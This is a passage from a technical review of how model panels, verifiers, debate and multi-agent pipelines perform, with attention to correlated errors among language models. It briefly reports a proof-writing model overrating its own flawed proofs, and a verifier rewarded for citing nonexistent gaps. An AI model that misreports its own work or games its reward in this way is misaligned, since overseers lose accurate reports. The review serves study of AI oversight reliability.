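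Kohli attributes these failures to correlated votes rather than to the methods, and argues that no weighting scheme can extract another independent opinion. That may be true, but weighting can still improve accuracy. Giving all the weight to the best judge, an extreme form of weighting, would close 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Finding the best judge requires examples with known answers, but so does calculating accuracy weights or overlap weights. On these three datasets, a designer with a few hundred checked examples and a panel with a clear leader would have done better to identify that leader and rely on it alone than to refine the vote.

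### When a panel beats its best member

When three models decide by majority vote, they overrule the best of the three only if the other two agree on a different answer. On two-option questions, the panel is therefore more accurate than its best member if it corrects more of that member's answers than it spoils.

Suppose a panel of three judges decides by majority vote. The best judge is right on 90 of 100 questions, the other two are each right 80% of the time, and all errors are independent. On average, the other two are both right on 6.4 of the 10 questions that the best judge missed, and both wrong on 3.6 of the 90 that it got right, so the panel scores 92.8%. If the other two are each right only 70% of the time, they fix 4.9 answers and spoil 8.1, and the panel scores 86.8%. With independent errors and equal accuracy, the other two must each be right more than 75% of the time for the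 panel to beat the best judge alone. Shared errors generally raise that threshold, because they make the other two more likely to be wrong on the questions that the best judge misses.

These conditions turn out to be uncommon when one combines models at random. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models:

| Benchmark | Trios tested | Trios that beat their best member | Average difference from best member |
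|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 4,060 | 9.95% | −3.7 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 1,540 | 4.68% | −2.7 points |
| MuSiQue (questions that combine several documents) | 1,140 | 0.61% | −7.1 points |

In every trio, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member missed, so there was always room to improve on the best member. But many trios combine a strong model with two much weaker ones, which a careful designer would avoid. The figures describe random combinations, and a deliberately chosen panel could do better.

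Kim also gives an exact formula for such trios. If B is the best member's accuracy, D the average share of questions on which two given members are both wrong, and F the share on which all three are wrong, then

panel's accuracy − best member's accuracy = 1 − B − 3D + 2F

In both invented panels above, B is 0.7 and D is 0.2. F is 0.1 for panel A, which gives a loss of 10 points, and 0.2 for panel B, which gives a gain of 10 points.

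Large panels, too, can suffer when their members differ in accuracy. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The models averaged about 0.75, with scores ranging from 0.577 to 0.905 for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The majority vote scored 0.843, which was much better than a typical member but would have ranked only fifth among the individual models.

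Differences in accuracy alone would not have caused this result, since a majority vote of 15 independent models with these scores would be right well over 95% of the time. But these models' mistakes overlapped heavily. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong votes rarely split between options.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This upper limit includes lucky guesses, and 15 models guessing independently would reach 98.7%, so it is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' claim that the group "knows" the answer even when the vote fails.

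### The case for panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), an influential argument for panels, used a different baseline. It compared a panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4, a larger model outside the panel. Kohli mistakenly describes this baseline as the average judge. The judges decided whether an answer matched a reference answer. The table shows their agreement with human judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

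| Question set | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost less than a seventh as much to run. On Natural Questions, however, each small model on its own also beat GPT-4, so voting contributed little to the advantage there. GPT-4's score rose from 0.627 to 0.725 when the prompt included an instruction not to overthink.

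The panel narrowly beat its best member on two sets and narrowly lost to it on the third. Its lead was clearer when the judges ranked chat models. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.917 with one based on human votes, compared with 0.883 for the best members and 0.817 for GPT-4. The panel's members were similar in ability, which is one of the conditions that favour a vote. For the ranking, the researchers also averaged the judges' scores instead of taking a majority, so opposite errors could partly cancel.

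A panel with few effective votes can still beat its best member. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) built a panel at Amazon to check whether a product's description supports a stated attribute, such as its colour. The panel had 21 judges (seven models with three prompts each) and was run on 12,726 products. The mean error correlation was 0.36, so the panel had only about 2.6 effective votes, but it scored 95.2%, against 92.1% for the best single judge.

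Scarinci and colleagues obtained the correct answers in a way that favoured the panel. The program that generated the products had labelled each one, and the researchers accepted the label for 88.9% of them because the panel's majority agreed with it. An expert checked 400 of these labels and overturned 12. From this audit, the researchers estimate that the panel endorsed wrong labels for about 2.1% of all the products. Counting those as errors reduces the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best judge's true accuracy could be anywhere from 90% to 94%, depending on how often it correctly disagreed with the panel on those products. The panel was probably more accurate than the best judge, but its three-point lead is uncertain.

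The same audit found no errors in 100 cases where all 21 judges agreed. Unanimity was less reliable on Kohli's ambiguous sentences, so its reliability has to be measured on the kind of question the panel will face.

A panel is also useful when nobody knows which member is best. Kohli identifies the best judge from the same answers used to score it, which a designer without checked examples can't do. The judges averaged about 67.5% on MNLI, so picking one at random would on average have scored 4.5 points below the panel. In Verga and colleagues' tests, Haiku was the best member on two question sets and Command R on the third, while the panel came first or second on all three.

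## Why do different models make the same mistakes, and can a team be chosen to avoid them?

Votes from models built by seven different developers can be worth little more than two independent votes, so using several suppliers does not guarantee independent judgements. Engineers had the same problem with human programmers in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. This masks a fault in one program only if the others rarely fail on the same input.

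### Separate programs that fail together

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the method with 27 programs written by students at two universities. The students worked alone from the same specification for an anti-missile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

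Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times the about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson analysed involved programs from both universities, so teaching at one university can't explain the overlap.

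Some of these faults came from shared misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give the wrong result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Three points on a line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of the two. Even faults that looked unrelated could make programs fail on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson explained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

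Voting still reduced failures. According to the reply, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a vote of three programs failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a vote of three would have failed on about one.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tried 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. Of these, 27 never failed on the next million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

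The most common fault was a geometric shortcut that appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. A smaller circle can sometimes enclose them, so these programs rejected some sets of points that did fit.

Ron and colleagues also evaluated every trio of programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Discarding that program would have lowered the single-program average to about 173. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, the same number on which at least two programs failed together within each language. Voting did not eliminate the failures that many programs shared.

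### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It used answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
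|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The measure counts only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not rise merely because good models agree on correct answers. The chance rate is lower for Hugging Face than for HELM because most Hugging Face questions have ten options, while HELM's have four.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs of models agree most. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing a basic architecture added 7.6. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more than two average ones. On HELM, the same increase in accuracy added 13.5 points, while a shared developer added only 2.2. The HELM regression left out architecture because developers often don't publish it.

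A developer's name can also be a poor guide to how similar two models are. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

### Why judges overrate models that share their errors

Suppose a judge has no answer key and marks an answer as correct if it matches its own. The error in the score it gives another model is then

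judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions where both give the same wrong answer − share where only the other model is right

Suppose a judge knows the right answer to 80 of 100 questions and marks a model's answer as correct when it matches its own. A weaker model is right on 60, including 4 that the judge gets wrong, so both are right on 56 and both are wrong on 16. If they give the same wrong answer on 10 of those 16, the judge marks 66 answers as correct. A stronger model is right on 90, including 14 that the judge gets wrong, so both are right on 76 and both are wrong on 6. If they give the same wrong answer on 4 of those 6, the judge marks 80 as correct. The stronger model is really ahead by 30 points, but by only 14 in the judge's marking.

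Kim and colleagues graded models using leading models' answers as the answer key. This method overrated models less accurate than the model that supplied the key, especially those from the same developer or family, and underrated more accurate ones.

Researchers already knew that models tend to favour their own output when acting as judges. Some leaderboards therefore leave the judge out of the ranking. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether the bias extends to other models that resemble the judge. Their measure of resemblance, CAPA, is

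similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For each question, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models assign to each option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If two models each give the correct option an average probability of 80% on four-option questions, the expected agreement is

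0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.653

If two models would agree 65.3% of the time by chance but actually agree 80% of the time, CAPA puts their similarity at (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. An older measure, error consistency, records only whether each model was right, so it would treat two models that are always wrong in different ways as perfectly similar. CAPA counts their different answers as disagreement.

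Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions, without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

Goel and colleagues found that judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. The control is imperfect because accuracy was measured on multiple-choice questions, while the judges scored free-text answers. Still, similarity was related to the scores of all nine judges, so excluding a judge from the models it ranks does not remove the bias.

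A judge can have this bias without recognising a related model or trying to help it. If it takes a false answer to be true, it will mark it correct whichever model gives it. Hiding which model wrote the answer won't help in that case, but giving the judge a reliable reference answer or a way to test the claim may.

### Why the errors overlap

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were later known, and reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. It suggests three causes: overlapping training data from the internet, similar training on human feedback, and similar architectures.

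Forecasts are a poor way to test these explanations, because the outcome makes errors overlap. If three forecasters each sensibly give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three are off by 70 points in the same direction. They would share this error even if they had nothing in common except the question.

People with varied backgrounds can also fail on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson's students did. Some problems have a hard part or a tempting shortcut that misleads many solvers. Language models have learned from similar texts, which may make them more likely to take the same shortcuts, so shared data and tempting mistakes can both be part of the explanation.

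A wrong answer key can also create apparent shared errors, because two models that both give the true answer are both marked wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes mistakes that benchmarks inherited from older datasets, labels that reward a response for meeting a formal rule rather than for being better, and questions with no single best answer.

Wrong answer keys could account for some of the extra agreement between accurate models. Suppose 20 of 1,000 four-option questions have a wrong key, and every model gives the true answer to those 20 and is marked wrong. Two weak models both miss the same 300 other questions and, choosing at random among the wrong options, give the same answer to 100 of them. Their measured agreement on questions where both are marked wrong is 120/320, or 37.5%. Two strong models both miss only 30 of the other questions and agree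 on 10, so their measured agreement is 30/50, or 60%. The strong models seem more alike, although both pairs choose at random when they are actually wrong.

Correcting the key and recalculating the agreement would show how large this effect is. Errors in the key are unlikely to explain all of the agreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found an average error correlation of 0.28 between models' answers on a set of simple statements with almost no labelling errors. The correlation was 0.24 on TruthfulQA, the noisiest set in the study. The geometric shortcut in the agents' programs was also a real mistake, not a fault in the reference program.

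Models can also make the same mistake because their instructions are ambiguous, and checking for this requires a different test. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to a passage that did not specify how programs should compare angles. Two methods that are equivalent in exact arithmetic gave different results near a threshold, because the task required rounded comparisons. If the failures disappear after someone clarifies the passage, the ambiguity was probably the cause; otherwise, the task itself may be difficult.

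Researchers can test whether a wrong answer is tempting by replacing the wrong options and leaving the question unchanged. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of analogies between proverbs, includes several kinds of wrong option. On the Arabic questions, near-matches accounted for 34.4% of the errors and options from randomly chosen themes for 26.9%, so resemblance to the right answer made an option somewhat more tempting.

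*ADAGE* also reports that models which get a question wrong tend to choose the same wrong option. Its measure is 1 if they all choose the same one and 0.33 if they divide evenly among three wrong options. On the Amharic questions, where models scored close to chance, the result was above 0.50. This is weak evidence of a shared error, because random guesses rarely divide evenly. If the measure is the share of wrong models that chose the most popular wrong option, ten models guessing at random would average about 0.49.

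Changing the order of multiple-choice options can reveal another cause of shared mistakes. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) studied which questions 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter rather than the question. Without this test, someone might have concluded that the models lacked the same knowledge.

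Shared data is harder to separate from shared training methods, because models from one developer usually share both. The regression by Kim and colleagues can't separate their effects. None of these papers ran a direct test, which would involve training some models on the same data with different methods and others on different data with the same method, then comparing their errors at equal accuracy.

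### What kind of variety helps?

A designer can still look for models that fail differently without knowing why they do. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared changing the model, the programming language and the style of prompt as ways of creating variety. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems in five languages with three kinds of prompt. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

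| What the five programs had in common | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| Same model | 24% |
| Same language | 37% |
| Same style of prompt | 42% |

Groups that mixed models achieved 44%, as did groups that mixed languages or prompts. Changing the model made the greatest difference, and changing the prompt made almost none. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input.

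But the groups of five programs from a single model were more reliable than the mixed ones, at 0.94 compared with 0.91. This is probably because strong models wrote more of the programs that passed the initial tests, so more of the single-model groups came from them. The mixed groups gained more from voting, but not enough to make up for their weaker members.

The same trade-off affects numerical measures of diversity. Kim, whose trios rarely beat their best member, examined five such measures. One is the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong. Two identical models that are each right half the time score 0.5, while two models that are each right 90% of the time and never make a mistake on the same question score 0.2. Across Kim's trios, this measure correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the members' average error rate, so using it to choose the most "diverse" team would largely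 mean choosing the weakest models.

The share of questions that both models get wrong is more useful, but its link to the benefit of voting is modest. After controlling for the best and average member accuracy, Kim found correlations of −0.40 on MMLU-Pro, −0.52 on TruthfulQA and −0.18 on MuSiQue. Controlling for all three members' accuracies weakened them to −0.28, −0.20 and −0.07. Kim's formula for trios shows that part of this link is arithmetic.

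Kim recommends measuring each model's accuracy first, then looking for complementary models among those of similar ability. The chosen team should be compared with the strongest single model on questions that were not used to choose either. Kim did not test this procedure as a whole.

### Choosing models by how they write

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict shared errors without test questions. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed them like computer files. If two answers take up much less space when compressed together than separately, they have patterns in common. They then repeated the comparison with the contents of each answer shuffled, to remove the effects of length and the mix of characters. This gave them a measure of how differently two models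 arrange their text.

Pairs that differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten benchmarks. The average correlation was −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity in meaning, but it shrank to between −0.11 and −0.13 when the researchers used stronger models to measure that similarity.

They then picked the 200 most diverse of the 501,942 possible teams of five and compared them with teams of similar accuracy. A team answered a question only if at least three members gave the same answer. The table shows results per 100 questions; the remaining questions went unanswered.

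| Benchmark | Wrong, diverse teams | Wrong, comparison teams | Correct, diverse teams | Correct, comparison teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 7.8 | 8.0 | 85.5 | 84.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 9.0 | 9.9 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| WorldSense | 3.2 | 4.6 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| BBEH-mini | 10.0 | 10.7 | 39.2 | 37.6 |
| GSM8K | 2.2 | 2.4 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| AIME | 0.2 | 0.5 | 71.1 | 71.0 |
| MuSR | 25.2 | 27.2 | 70.7 | 69.1 |
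| GPQA Diamond | 7.3 | 9.3 | 79.2 | 76.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42.7 | 47.0 | 11.2 | 12.4 |
| AGIEval | 6.8 | 7.3 | 90.7 | 90.1 |
| Average | 11.4 | 12.7 | 72.4 | 71.6 |

The diverse teams gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers, but less than one extra correct answer per 100 questions. About a third of that reduction came from Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse teams also gave fewer correct answers because they more often failed to reach a majority. This is an improvement if a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, for instance when unanswered questions go to a human. The table compares teams only with other teams, so it does not show whether either kind beat its best member.

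### Accuracy against independence

Gorbett and colleagues studied two overseers that each judge whether a claim is true. If the first wrongly accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the second a share p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the overlap added by correlation. If each overseer accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation ρ is 0.3, both accept the same false claim in 8.8% of cases (4% + 4.8%). Lowering ρ to 0.2 reduces this to 7.2%. Lowering each error rate to 15%, with ρ still at 0.3, reduces it to 6.1%.

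The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets, comparing the models' stated judgements with those of probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. With both methods set to accept claims equally often, pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims in their stated judgements, and pairs of probes jointly accepted 9.1%. Almost all of the improvement came from accuracy, with the first term of the formula falling from 9.3% to 5.4% and the second only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes had learned from labelled examples, while the models answered without any, so the comparison between internal activity and stated answers was uneven.

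Combining models from different families had little effect. With one kind of probe, it lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Across individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A designer therefore learns far more by testing a particular pair on relevant examples than by checking whether the models come from different families.

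Checking whether models accept contradictory claims can reveal some shared errors without labelled examples. Suppose two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and also "61 is larger than 72". Both must be wrong about one of the claims. But if both accept only the second claim, the check finds nothing, because their answers are wrong but consistent. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, and the check could establish only 2 to 11% without labels.

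## When does a critic, a verifier or a debate improve the answer?

A verifier can improve the answers a system releases even if it makes mistakes, including some that the proposer also makes. Suppose a proposer answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones passes 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are right. If the verifier tends to miss the same errors as the proposer and accepts 70% of wrong answers, it passes 28 of them. Then 66% of the accepted answers are right, not much better than the 60% without a verifier.

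| Outcome per 100 questions | Accepts 30% of wrong answers | Accepts 70% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 54 | 54 |
| Wrong, accepted | 12 | 28 |
| Right, rejected | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong, rejected | 28 | 12 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 82% | 66% |

Both verifiers reject six of the 60 right answers. A very strict verifier that accepts 45% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones would reject 33. Of the answers it accepts, 82% would still be right, because it is also three times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one.

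The benefit also depends on what happens after a rejection. The figures above hold if rejected questions go unanswered or go to a human. If the proposer instead tries again until the verifier accepts an answer, and each attempt has a fresh 60% chance of being right, 82% of the final answers are again right, after about 1.5 attempts per question. But if the proposer always gets the same 40 questions wrong, and the verifier's verdicts vary between attempts, the verifier eventually accepts a wrong answer to each of the 40, and accuracy falls back to 60%. This is a reason to prefer a critic that explains errors over a verifier that only rejects answers.

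Adding verifiers helps until the only errors left are ones they all miss. If two verifiers of the better kind make independent errors and both must accept, 93% of accepted answers are right, but about 11 right answers are rejected. But suppose 10 of the 40 wrong answers contain a mistake that no available verifier recognises. Even if the verifiers catch every other wrong answer and never reject a right one, only 60 of the 70 accepted answers, or 86%, will be right.

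*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses such ceilings and concludes that designers should measure a verifier on the proposer's own mistakes, because it may be excellent at catching random errors but poor at catching the ones that proposer tends to make. In a simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), requiring four verifiers with separate blind spots to agree cut the blind-spot rate from 0.76 to 0.40, but took four times as many calls.

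### When checking is easier than producing

A verifier offers little more than a second opinion if the only way to check an answer is to solve the problem again. Checking is easier when a short procedure can test the answer. Filling in a sudoku may take an hour, while checking the finished grid takes a minute. The difficulty also depends on the exact claim being checked. Following a route is enough to confirm that it leads out of a maze, but confirming that it is the shortest route requires ruling out all the others.

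In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), models solved 60 to 74% of a set of programming and logic problems. The same models correctly judged whether a proposed solution was right 76 to 91% of the time.

Those numbers do not by themselves show that checking is easier than solving. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems. To judge a first answer, it solves the problem again and calls the first answer wrong if the two differ. If the two attempts are independent and never produce the same wrong answer, the verdict is wrong only when the first attempt was right and the second wrong, which happens 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of the time. The model would therefore judge 76% of answers correctly, even though its only way of checking is to solve the problem again.

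The logic problems, however, are easier to check than to solve. In ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the solver has to find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Finding the rule is hard, but anyone can test a proposed rule on the example grids.

### Tests and proof checkers

When a program can do the checking, the user can trust a procedure that a fluent explanation can't sway, rather than an agent's judgement. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) shows how well this can work. Models proposed counterexamples to mathematical claims, and a separate program for each claim accepted or rejected them. One of the researchers then judged 177 of the proposals by hand and found that 99 of the 101 accepted by the programs were valid and 74 of the 76 rejected were invalid.

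Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, wrote the checking programs, so the procedure was only as good as those programs. Other model-written checkers do far worse. In one batch of 222 from *VerifierBench* (2026), between 68 and 75 checkers, depending on the condition, rejected every test case, good or bad, and accounted for more than 93% of all false rejections. A designer can find such a checker by testing it on one answer known to be right. The counterexample researchers used a similar test to build a strict pool of 2,389 claims, including a claim only if its program accepted the counterexample Gemini had supplied.

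Tests can also be wrong. When Elasky and colleagues had models debate solutions to BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the debates revealed tests that did not match the written specification. A critic can therefore be useful even where tests exist, because it can check the tests themselves.

A formal proof checker such as Lean covers every possible case, while tests try only some. It accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the stated assumptions. Anyone relying on the result must trust the checker's code, but not the proof's author or any reviewer.

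A proof checker does not check whether the statement being proved is the right one. Suppose someone wants to prove that a sorting program works, and writes the requirement as "the output is always in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the statement also has to say that the output contains exactly the items in the input. Contradictory assumptions are another problem, because any conclusion follows from them. Someone still has to read the statement and decide whether it captures the goal, though this is usually much less work than reading the proof.

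Models that check proofs are less dependable than Lean. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) used OpenAI's Codex to attack proofs in economic theory. Codex sometimes flagged harmless differences in convention, and a human had to separate these from the valid objections. A false lemma that both the proposer and Codex accepted would go unnoticed.

### A verifier for the verifier

Most mathematical proofs are in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to verify them. It lists the problems in a proof and then gives a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). Experts had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale, and in training the verifier earned

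reward = 1 − |verifier's score − experts' score|

Under this formula, a verifier that matched the experts' score of 0.5 for a proof earned the full reward even if the gap it described did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier, or "meta-verifier", to judge whether the listed problems were real and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by its rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs remained as accurate.

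The meta-verifier thus improved the verifier's reasons but not its verdicts. Even that improvement is uncertain, because the meta-verifier measured it and the verifier had been trained to score well with the meta-verifier. Good reasons still matter a great deal if another agent has to use them to revise a proof.

The chain of verifiers can stop at two because the meta-verifier's job is easier than the verifier's. The verifier may have to go through the whole proof to find a hidden gap, while the meta-verifier only has to look at one step to confirm a gap the verifier has reported. The meta-verifier also trained on analyses that human experts had rated.

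The model that wrote the proofs tended to claim that its own proofs were correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues changed its reward so that 76% depended on the quality of the proof and 24% on an accurate self-assessment. A worthless proof could then earn 0.24 if the model scored it 0, but earned nothing if the model scored it 1.

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each 64 times. It then revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. Human experts graded the results, which included complete solutions to five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

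Repeating a check 64 times makes it more likely to catch a flaw, but also more likely to fault a perfect proof. If each analysis independently has a 5% chance of noticing a flaw, all 64 miss it with a probability of 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. If each has a 1% chance of faulting a perfect proof, that proof passes all 64 only 53% of the time. Repetition doesn't help with flaws the model can't recognise, which are a real possibility here because the same model wrote and checked the proofs.

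### Do assigned roles help?

Many systems have models act as planner, executor and critic without training them for those roles. Barrak, whose terms "repair" and "harm" the first section introduced, tested eight such pipelines built from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The multiple-choice questions covered code (PythonIO), logic (LogiQA) and school and university entrance exams (AGIEval). The planner also gave the first answer, which the executor and critic could then change.

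The pipelines barely beat the best single model. Three copies of Gemini scored 93.5% on AGIEval, compared with 92.4% for Gemini alone, a difference of three questions. On LogiQA they scored 85.2% compared with 84.5%, a difference of two questions, and on PythonIO both scored 99.2%. According to Barrak, pipelines with structured handoffs cost two to three times as much as a single model.

Weaker models appear to have gained much more. In a simple pipeline, three copies of Claude scored 61.4% on PythonIO. When Barrak made the agents pass on their answers in a fixed format and tracked each stage's mistakes, the score rose to 97.6%. Barrak credits the structured handoff between agents. But Barrak's error rates for planners make it possible to work out how often the first answer was already right:

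| Model and benchmark | Alone | First answer in structured pipelines | Final answer, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, PythonIO | 53.5% | 96.1% | 97.6% |
| Claude, AGIEval | 58.2% | 86.6% | 89.7% |
| Claude, LogiQA | 79.5% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o, PythonIO | 69.3% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o, AGIEval | 43.7% | 59.5% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o, LogiQA | 67.5% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

The middle column averages over all the structured pipelines in which the model went first. On PythonIO, Claude improved by about 43 points before any other agent had seen its answer. Checking can't explain this, so the instructions or the answer format probably do. Only GPT-4o on AGIEval gained much from the later stages, where it improved by about 18 points.

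Barrak also recommends using repair rates to assign models to roles, with Claude as executor because it repaired 10% of answers in that role, compared with 1.3% for Gemini. These rates seem to be shares of all AGIEval questions, not of the wrong answers that reached each model. Claude sometimes came after GPT-4o, which got 40% of its first answers wrong, while Gemini only came after Claude or another copy of itself. Gemini had far fewer mistakes to repair, so the comparison is weak evidence of which model repairs mistakes better.

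Longer tasks leave more room for a check to go wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified failures in 1,642 records of multi-agent runs on seven platforms, using older models. Problems with verification made up 23.5% of the failures:

- The check was wrong (9.1%).
- The check was missing or incomplete (8.2%).
- The system stopped too early (6.2%).

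Wrong checks, which adding a verifier would not have fixed, were slightly more common than missing ones. The gain from better verification could still exceed 23.5%, because a good verifier might also have caught failures that Cemri and colleagues put in other categories, such as an agent ignoring part of its task.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which studies agents that keep their information private, adds more specific failures. In one, "detection without consequence", an agent notices a problem and nothing happens. In another, agents rely on corroboration that nobody has checked. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in forecasting, where the later stages of a pipeline gave a confident probability without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance.

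### Does central checking stop errors from spreading?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The tasks included web research, financial analysis and software repair. In independent teams, a final step joined the agents' outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator divided up the work and checked the results.

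Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised ones only 4.4 times. It would be easy to read this as a count of wrong answers. In fact, the factor estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text the agents produced along the way. The share of tasks that ended in failure differed far less:

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failures relative to one agent | Reported amplification |
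|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Discussion among peers | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator and peer discussion | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The amplification factor did not significantly predict success after Kim and colleagues controlled for the other features of the teams. Centralised teams did clearly better than independent ones, but the orchestrator also planned and combined the work, so checking may not explain the whole difference. On average, centralised teams only matched a single agent.

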